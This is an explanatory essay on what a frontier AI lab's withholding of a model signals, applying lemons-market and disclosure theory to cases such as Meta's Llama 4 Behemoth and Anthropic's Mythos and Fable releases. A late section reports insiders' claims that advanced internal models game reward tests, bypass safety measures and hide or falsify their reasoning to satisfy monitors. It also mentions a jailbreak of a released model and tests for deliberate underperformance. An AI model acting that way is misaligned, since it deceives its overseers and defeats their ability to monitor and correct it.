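# When Withholding a Frontier AI Model Signals Danger and When It Signals Weakness

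## What an AI lab can withhold, and who is watching

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A small number of companies, usually called labs, build these models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Labs do not release every model they build or publish everything they know about their models, and "withholding" here means either. Outsiders have to guess the reason, because a lab hiding a disappointing model can look the same as a lab that fears how people would use a very capable one. Economists have studied a similar problem since the late 1970s, when they began to ask what a buyer should conclude from a seller's silence.

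Labs used to publish far more. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, described how technology companies recruited researchers from universities with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Google's paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design on which OpenAI then built its GPT models. One early exception was OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but the larger change came with the commercial race that ChatGPT set off. By early 2024, Albergotti reported, leading firms were asking staff to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers altogether. Anthropic still published its safety research but withheld findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta remained the outlier, with public research and a partly open model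 family. Competition alone was enough to produce most of this secrecy, so a lab's silence may have an ordinary commercial explanation.

### From training to release

A frontier model begins with pretraining, in which it learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and other data. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The lab saves and tests snapshots of the model along the way. It may also keep a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, so that testers can measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse requests.

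The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the lab that built it. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successors. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a 2025 commentary from AI Frontiers, reported that this period lasted months for each of the major models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will be used inside the labs first. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks such as AI research or the upkeep of training systems, even if customers can use it too. On their definition, a lab can release a model and still conceal its own most consequential uses of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026)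 adds that when a public product goes wrong, people notice and the company often responds, whereas internal use produces no such signal.

A lab may then choose restricted release, giving access only to selected partners. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, and set aside $100 million in usage credits.

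General release opens a model to anyone, though often with parts closed off. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a few trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, went on general sale. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically redirects certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also redirects some requests that look like distillation (training another model on the first one's answers), which protects Anthropic's business at least as much as the public.

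The main accompanying document is the system card, a lab's published report on a model's capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages. It describes the training data in general terms and explains how the company reached its release decision. Long chapters cover whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how well it attacks software, and whether it behaves as its makers intend. The card also reports scores on standard benchmarks and tests of whether the model deliberately underperforms in dangerous-capability evaluations. The company ran most of the tests itself, and outside groups, including government bodies, ran the others. The card also gives dates, which labs seldom do. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour and six weeks before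 the card appeared.

### Two decisions, four combinations

Whether to release a model and whether to publish evidence about it are separate decisions, and a lab can combine them in four ways.

- The lab releases the model and publishes evidence. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which came with a system card.
- The lab releases the model and withholds evidence. Google put its early Gemini models on the market while sharing little about how they worked; a launch without a system card belongs here too.
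- The lab withholds the model and publishes evidence. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, the first time it had issued a system card without a general release.
- The lab withholds both. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had internal models far stronger than anything they sold, and the public learned of the safety worries about them from unnamed sources.

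From here on, "silence" means withholding without giving checkable evidence of the reason. A lab that withholds a model but publishes a thorough account of why is not silent.

A lab can also share a lot of one kind of evidence about a model and little of another. Mills noted that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A year earlier, according to AI Frontiers, OpenAI had disclosed that an unreleased model performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, months before outsiders could use it. Such results are strong evidence that a model is capable, but they give outsiders almost no information about whether its safeguards hold.

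### Weakness, danger and the duller explanations

A withheld model is weak if it is less capable than outsiders would otherwise assume. Even a model that beats everything on sale is weak in this sense if the market had expected something much better. Some people suspected that Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in 2025 and then held back, fell short of expectations. A model is dangerous if it could cause serious harm once released, either because people misuse it or through its own actions.

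A model can be both disappointing and dangerous. Suppose outsiders expect a lab's next model to lead the field, but it only matches last year's best. If last year's best could already help an intruder get into a hospital's network, and the new model's safeguards are weak, then the new model is dangerous too. Danger depends on what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and safeguards can fail even in an unimpressive model.

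A dispute in June 2026 centred on this distinction. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for every customer to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the cause to be a "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. It conceded that probably no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, but argued that this one had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of this, but the government's letter gave no specifics against which to check its account.

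The episode also shows that a lab may withhold a model because a government has told it to. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on June 30 that the Commerce Department had removed the limits after a review. The models had been unavailable for more than two weeks because of an official's decision, so their absence gave no new information about their quality. A government request can have the same effect as an order. OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to, though it objected to the practice becoming the long-term default. It released them broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). In September, the White House reportedly wanted American systems secured before OpenAI and Anthropic shared models with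 testers in Britain, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

Outsiders cannot always tell when a government is behind a delay. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The administration finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the text was still unpublished.

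A lab may also lack the computers to serve a model to everyone. The forum post *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* argues that Mythos cost about five times as much as Opus 4 partly because Anthropic and its cloud partners had to run it on hardware not quite suited to its size. It adds that the cost might fall to about twice Opus 4's by the end of 2026 as better machines arrived. This is an outsider's estimate, but if it is roughly right, a lab short of machines has a reason to limit access that is unrelated to weakness or danger.

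A lab may also withhold a model for commercial reasons, either to wait for a better time to launch or because it decides the model is worth more used internally than sold. AI Frontiers questioned why a lab would sell competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. In its example, Google's engineers already had a coding assistant that was trained on the company's proprietary data and unavailable to anyone outside.

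These motives can mix, since a lab can sincerely believe that a model is hazardous and still be glad of a reason to withhold it while chips are scarce. The newsletter Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raised the cynics' question of why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and gave an economic answer.

### The audiences

Several groups draw conclusions from whatever a lab decides, and each looks for different things. Customers want to know whether the model will do their work, what it will cost, and whether it will still be available next month. They dislike heavy safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged complaints from many Fable users that its protections were too broad. Investors want to know whether the money spent on training has produced a lead, and whether the lab can turn that lead into sales. A model too dangerous to sell is mixed news for investors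 because it proves the lab's skill but earns little.

Rivals read the same signs for clues to strategy. Charnock and colleagues note that details of how a lab divides its computing power could reveal a new training run well before release, and that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research. Regulators want to know how much harm a model could do, both inside and outside the lab. A lab that admits its models work for long stretches with little human supervision may invite their scrutiny. The public mostly has to decide whom to trust, and published disclosures help because people can check a lab's later claims against them.

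One piece of news can please one of these groups and alarm another. Mills's sources described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Investors may focus on the first claim and regulators on the second. A lab would like to look strong to investors and harmless to regulators, but the easiest way to look harmless is to play down what the model can do, and investors read those statements too. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs give the public high-level summaries and share sensitive details in confidence with regulators and trusted auditors. That would ease the conflict for the lab, but everyone else would have only the summaries.

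### Four terms from probability and game theory

A prior belief is the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing new evidence. Suppose outsiders believe that, of 100 newly trained models, 30 are weak, 10 are dangerous and 60 are neither. These numbers are invented for illustration, and for simplicity no model is both weak and dangerous.

Updating means revising a prior in light of evidence. Suppose that of 100 models, 30 are weak, 10 are dangerous and 60 are ordinary, and that labs withhold 60% of the weak models, 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the ordinary ones. They then withhold 18 weak models, 8 dangerous ones and 12 ordinary ones, or 38 in all. An outsider who learns only that a lab has withheld a model should therefore raise the estimated chance that it is weak from 30% to about 47% (18 in 38), and the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 10% to about 21% (8 in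 38). Weakness is still the better guess, even though labs withhold a larger share of dangerous models, because there were three times as many weak models to begin with.

Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose releasing a model has a 95% chance of earning a lab $100 million and a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs it $3 billion. The expected value, in millions of dollars, is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000, a loss of $55 million. The lab does better to withhold the model, even though a release would probably go well. The calculation includes only losses that the lab bears or cares about. Together, these losses are the release cost, which includes liability, help to rivals, computing expense and any harm to others that matters to the lab.

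The example above took the labs' habits as fixed, but labs consider how outsiders will react when they decide what to withhold. If customers didn't hold a withheld model against a lab, more labs with weak models would hide them. Customers would eventually notice and grow suspicious, and some labs would change their behaviour again. This adjustment stops at an equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone and everyone's beliefs fit what the others actually do. In some equilibria, different types of lab act alike, which economists call pooling. If labs withheld weak, dangerous and ordinary models at the same rate, the withheld ones would again be 30% weak and 10% dangerous, and an outsider would learn nothing from a lab's decision to withhold a model.

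## Why silence should reveal weakness

Pooling is hard to sustain when labs can prove how good their models are. If outsiders judge every silent lab by the average, a lab with an above-average model loses by staying silent, so it publishes. That lowers the average among the labs still silent, which gives the next-best lab a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the lab with the worst model is silent, and outsiders can then infer from its silence that its model is the worst.

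The idea grew out of George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average one is worth, so owners of good cars keep them. Average quality falls, and in the extreme case only the worst cars, the "lemons", remain on sale. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, examined what happens when the owner of something good can have its quality certified instead of leaving the market. Using examples from the labour market, Viscusi found that certification "unravels from the top down". The best get certified first, and the next best follow to avoid being mistaken for the rest.

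*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines whether a monopolist can escape this pressure. New products often have only one seller, so buyers have no rival product to compare them with. Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers read every vague statement as the worst case that fits it, so the seller does best by telling the whole truth. A lab whose model has no close rival therefore faces the same pressure to disclose.

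Grossman's buyers need to be able to reason about the seller's motives, but they don't need past dealings with the seller. Suppose two sellers of different quality made the same statement and got the same price. That price would reflect a mixture of the two qualities, so the better seller could earn more by proving its quality and would stop making the same statement as the other.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made essentially the same argument with a "persuasion game". A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal any of them, but can't misreport them. The buyer's estimate of the product's quality q is E[q | x] after seeing the full data x, and E[q | r(x)] after seeing only the salesman's report r(x). The salesman could always show everything, so in equilibrium the report must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure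 would: E[q | r(x)] ≥ E[q | x], whatever the data. But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses what to report, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", is right on average, so across all the data the salesman might hold, both estimates average out to the product's average quality. If one estimate is never lower than the other and their averages are equal, the two must be equal every time. The report therefore conceals nothing that would have changed the buyer's estimate.

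Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. Anyone reading a lab's launch announcement, with its handful of chosen benchmarks, is in much the same position.

### Five labs

Suppose five labs have models that would score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test everyone trusts. Buyers know the five scores but not which lab has which, so to them each lab is equally likely to have any of the scores. Buyers pay according to the score they expect, and a lab publishes its score only if it gains by doing so.

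| Scores of the labs still silent | Score buyers assume for a silent lab | Labs that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | none |

At the start, buyers assume that the lab with a score of 40 would score 60, so it would stay silent if the others did. Once the three better labs have published, buyers lower their estimate to 30, and the lab has to publish its mediocre score to avoid being taken for something worse. The lab with a score of 20 gains nothing by publishing, because buyers will assume 20 even if it stays silent.

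The rows are steps in an argument and need not be separated in time. If every lab can work through the table in advance, four of them publish on the first day. Outsiders can infer from silence only that a model is at the bottom of the range they think possible. Had the scores been 92, 94, 96, 98 and 100, they would have inferred that the silent lab's model scored 92, which might be excellent.

### What the argument assumes

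In their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight assumptions behind the result, including a single, well-defined dimension of quality and a public that knows how quality is distributed. They call several of the eight strong. For an AI lab, six premises matter most.

- Outsiders know that the information exists. Milgrom's basic model goes further and lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A lab may have a model, or a test result, that nobody outside has heard of, and then nobody notices the silence.
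- The information is verifiable, which means that a lab can keep it back but can't fake it once shown. Grossman's example of a claim that fails this test is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", since nobody has defined "best". An AI lab can make equally loose claims, or tune a model to do well on a particular benchmark.
- Disclosure is free. If it costs something, only sellers above a certain quality, the disclosure threshold, will bother. A lab that publishes may help its rivals, and one that releases a model bears the full release cost.
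- Every audience prefers the same direction, and the lab knows it. Buyers of apples all want more apples, but a high score on a hacking test may please a lab's investors and alarm its regulators.
- Audiences draw the sceptical inference. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may go on believing their own hospital is above average even when it publishes no ratings. A lab's customers may likewise never notice that a benchmark is missing from a launch announcement, and experiments have found people less suspicious of silence than the theory requires.
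- The lab did not choose whether to become informed. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose what it found. A lab can skip a test for a dangerous capability and truthfully report that it has no result.

*Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* disputes De and Nabar's 1991 argument that unreliable certificates prevent full unraveling. It finds that an equilibrium separating good sellers from bad ones does exist once the model includes the buyer's decision whether to buy. A noisy benchmark may therefore be good enough, though one that labs can manipulate is a different problem.

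The small number of frontier labs also makes it harder to infer weakness from silence. Dranove and Jin cite work by Board showing that two competing firms may both stay silent even when disclosure is free, because clear information about quality would start a price war. They also note that no cigarette manufacturer wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for all of them. A lab with comparatively good safety results could hesitate to publish them for the same reason, if doing so would remind customers of the dangers being tested for.

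*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats several of these complications as a single cost of disclosure that outsiders can't observe. A company with nothing to disclose then behaves like one whose cost is infinite. Without this cost, the model gives the same result as Viscusi, Grossman and Milgrom.

### Streetcar companies in the 1890s

Disclosure laws now cover most of what companies would otherwise choose to publish, so a clean test of unraveling is hard to find. Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020), in *Learning to Disclose*, found one in the American streetcar industry of the 1890s, when companies were raising large sums from distant investors and had no general duty to report earnings to them. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, a respected business newspaper, began a quarterly supplement that printed the companies' earnings. Conditions were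 close to ideal because investors could assume that a company knew its own earnings, the newspaper paid for the printing, and readers trusted its figures. Earnings relative to invested capital explained 58% of the differences in share prices.

About a quarter of the companies in the sample still withheld their earnings at first. Within about two years, 95% were disclosing them, and the average quality of the companies that remained silent fell as the better ones began to report.

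Bourveau and colleagues explain the delay by how many steps ahead a company thinks. A company that thinks one step ahead expects investors to treat silent companies as average, so it publishes only if it is better than average, like the labs scoring 80 and 100 in the first row of the table. A company that thinks two steps ahead realises that above-average companies will publish, so it must publish even if it is somewhat below average. Their model suggests that companies learned to think further ahead with practice. This supports the theory as an account of where a market ends up, but it also means that early silence is poor evidence of weakness, because a silent company in the first supplement might have had bad earnings or might not have thought the matter through.

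### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the closest thing to a test case among AI labs. According to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025), it had 288 billion active parameters, the internal values a model uses to process each piece of text. Meta called it "one of the smartest LLMs in the world" and claimed that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta had already used Behemoth to train two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, which it released in April 2025. Meta did not present Behemoth as too dangerous to release.

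In mid-May *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed the launch of Behemoth, first planned for its April developer conference and then for June, until the autumn or later. According to Quartz's summary of the report, engineers were struggling to improve on earlier Llama models, and staff were debating whether the gain was large enough to justify a release. The *Journal*'s sources also doubted that real-world performance would match Meta's public claims. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, added that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team, and that Meta had never publicly committed to a release date and did not comment on the report.

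Meta's shares closed down more than 2% that Thursday. The fall is thin evidence that investors were marking down a silent company, because technology shares often move that much in a day and the figure isn't adjusted for the rest of the market. Investors may also have been more worried about Meta's spending than about one model, since Nusca put its planned capital expenditure for the year at about $72 billion, most of it for AI. Meta's advertising business earned so much that even a complete failure of Behemoth might have moved the shares very little. The fall also coincided with a newspaper report full of inside information, so it can't show how investors had interpreted the earlier silence.

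Two months later, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, called Behemoth a failed training run. They believed one cause was the way the model divided long texts into fixed blocks. At the start of each block, the model had limited access to earlier text, which made long chains of reasoning difficult. They also thought Meta had hurt the model by changing its data source partway through training, before the company had a reliable way to clean the new data. These are outsiders' judgments, but they are more specific than anything Meta said, and they fit the *Journal*'s account.

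Meta appears never to have released Behemoth to the public. By 2026 Meta's leading models were called Muse Spark and came from a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Patel and colleagues noted that Meta still passed some of Behemoth's abilities on to Scout and Maverick, although neither was the best model of its size.

Several of the premises held reasonably well. Meta had told outsiders that Behemoth existed and that it had test results for the model. Developers and investors both wanted a stronger model, so Meta had little reason to look weaker than it was. Meta could also have proved the model's quality without spending much. A model that size is expensive to run for the public, but Meta could have let an independent group test it, and it had been giving Llama models away for two years.

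The claims about Behemoth were hard to verify. "One of the smartest" was too vague to check, like the boast of Grossman's ulcer doctor. The benchmark scores were more precise, but outsiders couldn't rerun the tests without the model. Meta had also damaged its credibility that April, when it emerged that the Llama model it had entered on a popular chatbot leaderboard was not the version it had released. Quartz reported that Meta later admitted to optimising the entry for the leaderboard. Even if every claimed score for Behemoth was accurate, a model can win on several science benchmarks and still disappoint its users. Milgrom's buyer with limited attention would have assumed that the unreported results were no better than the weakest one Meta published.

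Meta may not have been fully informed, either. Patel and colleagues believed it lacked the tests to show that its method of splitting long texts would limit reasoning. If so, some of what looked like concealment was ignorance, though there is no sign that the ignorance was deliberate.

It is harder to establish whether audiences drew the sceptical inference, because for the first few weeks they had little evidence for it. The missed dates were internal targets, so without the leak, outsiders in mid-May would have known only that Meta had announced a model the month before and not yet released it, which is hardly suspicious. Delays were also common at the time. Quartz pointed out that OpenAI had postponed GPT-5, which it released that August.

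Nearly all the evidence in May 2025 that Behemoth was weak therefore came from leaks. Insiders supplied both the dates that showed the model was delayed and the explanation for the delay. The silence became better evidence as months passed with no release and no independent test of a model that Meta had ranked above its rivals. By the time Meta was promoting Muse Spark instead, an outsider who had never read the *Journal* could reasonably have concluded that Behemoth had fallen short.

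Muse Spark shows why the early weeks deserve so little weight. Meta had postponed developers' access to the model several times and still had no date for it in early June 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026). An outsider who remembered Behemoth might have expected another failure. On July 9, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced what the company called a significant upgrade, with large gains in coding and computer use. Less than two months later, Wheatley (2026) reported on version 1.3 in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*.

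## When outsiders do not know that a model exists

Meta announced Behemoth before going quiet about it, so people could notice when the company didn't release it. Labs rarely announce models they may never release. If a lab has a disappointing model that outsiders don't know about, it can say nothing, and they may assume it has no new model yet.

In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye modeled managers who may or may not have learned something about their company's value. His crucial assumption was that a manager who has learned nothing can't prove it, an assumption that *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) also makes. Investors who hear nothing therefore don't know whether the manager is ignorant or hiding bad news. As a result, managers with good news publish it, and those with bad news stay silent and pass for managers who have learned nothing. *Disclosure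 when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extended the model.

A lab is in the same position. It can prove that it has a good model by letting people test it, but no test can show that a lab has no model.

### The disclosure threshold

Suppose that a lab with a finished model can publish its quality at no cost, can't fake the result, and wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. The model uses these symbols:

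- x is the quality of a lab's model, and E[x] is the average quality of all the models a lab might have.
- F(x) is the probability that a model's quality is x or lower.
- q is the probability that a lab has nothing to show. (Milgrom used the same letter for quality.)
- t is the disclosure threshold. A lab with a model better than t publishes, and a lab with a worse one stays silent.

Outsiders who see a silent lab have to average over two possibilities. The lab may have nothing, in which case they expect its eventual model to be average, E[x]. Or it may have a model worse than t. A lab whose model is exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so outsiders' estimate of a silent lab has to equal t. That happens when

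q(E[x] − t) = (1 − q) ∫ F(x) dx,

where the integral runs from the lowest possible quality up to t. The left side measures how far the labs with nothing pull the estimate above t. The right side measures how far the hidden models pull it below, because the integral equals the average amount by which models fall short of t, counting any model above t as zero. Bertomeu and colleagues give a more general version with a fixed cost of disclosure, which reduces to this one when the cost is zero.

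If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, E[x] is 1/2, the integral is t²/2, and the solution is t = √q/(1 + √q). With q = 0.25, t is 1/3. Among 100 labs, 25 have no model, and outsiders expect an average quality of 1/2 from them. Of the 75 with a model, 25 have one below 1/3, with an average quality of 1/6. So 50 labs are silent, and their average is (25 × 1/2 + 25 × 1/6) / 50 = 1/3, which equals t.

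Unraveling begins here too, but it stops a third of the way up the scale because labs with nothing to publish keep the average for silent labs from falling further. Outsiders credit a silent lab with a quality of 0.33 even if its model is only 0.1. A lab with a model of 0.4 publishes, although the model is below average, because silence would make it look worse. Companies also volunteer bad news in this way. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises among managers' earnings forecasts, although fear of lawsuits could explain some of them.

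### Why silence grows more damaging

The cover wears thin as outsiders become surer that a model exists. The table applies the same formula to four values of q.

| Chance that a lab has nothing (q) | Outsiders' estimate of a silent lab (t) | Share of silent labs that are hiding a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

When q falls, a silent lab is more likely to be hiding a model, so outsiders lower their estimate. Labs with the best hidden models then publish them, which lowers the estimate for the rest. A lab with a model of 0.3 would keep quiet at q = 0.25 and publish at q = 0.10. The effect is gradual, though, and even when outsiders are 99% sure that a lab has a model, the worst 9% of models stay hidden.

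Time alone can lower q. Suppose a lab without a model has a 50% chance of finishing one each quarter. Outsiders rate the lab at 0.41 after one silent quarter, 0.33 after two and 0.20 after four. Guttman and colleagues prove a related result for a company that has published one piece of news and may have a second. The longer the second piece stays unpublished, the worse investors expect it to be.

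The same paper has a more surprising result, which is that a late announcement is not in itself a bad sign. Suppose that a lab may learn two test scores, each in either spring or autumn, and that by the end of the year it has published only one. Outsiders should think at least as well of the lab if it published that score in the autumn as if it published it in the spring. When the score comes out in the autumn, they can reason that if the lab had known only the missing score in the spring, it would have published it then unless it was very poor. They should therefore expect the missing score to be worse if the lab has it, but they should also think it less likely that the lab has it, and the paper proves that the second effect always outweighs the first.

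A leak can also stop a developer from pretending it has no model. Jung and Kwon point out that managers who respond to bad news from elsewhere with figures showing that things are less bad than investors feared must have been withholding those figures. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported Behemoth's troubles, Meta had a strong reason to release any result better than the report suggested. It didn't comment, which was a worse sign than its silence before the leak.

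### How far internal models are ahead

The biggest labs almost certainly have at least one unreleased model. Anthropic described one, called "Model 2", in an August 2026 risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had found a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release.

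That practice changes what q has to mean, because outsiders can be sure that a large lab has an in-house model without knowing whether it has one that it once meant to launch. If a lab's intended flagship failed, the lab could call it exploratory afterwards, and no outsider could show otherwise. Meta gave up this excuse when it announced Behemoth. Nothing suggests that Model 2 was a failed flagship, since Anthropic's staff relied on it. But the company was unsure exactly how good the model was, and Axios quoted its admission that its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability.

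Outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so estimates of the gap between internal and public models are rough. In *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guessed that working inside a frontier lab was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That figure covers everything an employee learns that helps with safety work, not only models' capabilities. Past gaps in capability were sometimes much longer. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the advance behind its o1 reasoning model secret for ten months. Buck, writing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but before the June releases, thought competition had since shortened the delay. He expected it to lengthen again if one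 lab got far enough ahead to stop worrying about rivals.

The same delay also hides more progress when AI is advancing faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates frontier models, that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the historical rate, a delay of 2.5 months hides what used to be five months of progress.

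Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release.

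The most common reason participants gave for withholding models, in 12 interviews, was that a lab would not want to speed up its competitors. Ten mentioned scarce computing power. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of AI researchers' salaries, in which case a lab would be foolish to use it to serve customers. Only six raised security or the spread of dangerous capabilities. As reasons against withholding, ten cited labs' need for revenue and investment, and seven thought governments might step in. One participant expected labs to use their largest models internally and sell smaller ones trained on their output, which would let a lab release new products regularly while keeping its best model hidden.

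The sample was small and partly self-selected. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and some of those who accepted had been recommended. Still, the interviewees' reasons matter for interpreting silence. In Dye's model, labs hide only their worst models. If labs also hide their best ones to keep an edge over rivals, an unannounced model could be among a lab's worst or its best.

Rivals must make the same guess about one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would both lose everything in a disaster, which becomes possible when AI capability runs ahead of safety research. Each would accept "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety research, if it could trust the other to do the same. But each sees the other's progress only after a delay. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed and the delay is six months, a company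 that breaks the arrangement can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Pacing fails whatever the delay if the risk of disaster is low, and holds whatever the delay if the risk is high enough. At risks in between, it holds only if the delay is short. A company that really has slowed down is like Dye's uninformed manager, because it can't prove that it has no newer model.

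### What insiders told Axios

In November 2026 Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

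The sources gave two technical reasons for concern. First, labs train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Second, labs have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they act, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

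OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills reported, neither spokesperson denied that the companies had much stronger models in-house.

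Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but readers can't tell how independent they were. Twenty people who attended the same meetings may all be repeating one colleague's test result. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources had worked with the models. Labs divide up sensitive information, and Buck estimated that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter, so "many" could mean a large minority or a small one. The sources' motives may be mixed as well. Anthropic had recently gone public, and a story that its unreleased models are almost too powerful to control could please shareholders, including employees who own stock.

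The claim about capability is better supported than the claim about danger. It fits what Anthropic had already disclosed about Model 2, and both labs had published work by unreleased models that outsiders could examine. The claims about hidden reasoning and failed containment came from internal tests that outsiders could not repeat, though the companies' own leaders lent them some support. In September, the head of Anthropic's alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended, had written publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

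### Mathematical proofs as evidence

A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence of capability because people can check it without access to whatever produced it, which they couldn't do with Behemoth's benchmark scores. Mathematicians can go through a proof line by line, and software can check one written in a formal language. A lab can therefore show that it has an exceptional model while revealing almost nothing about how it works and letting nobody use it.

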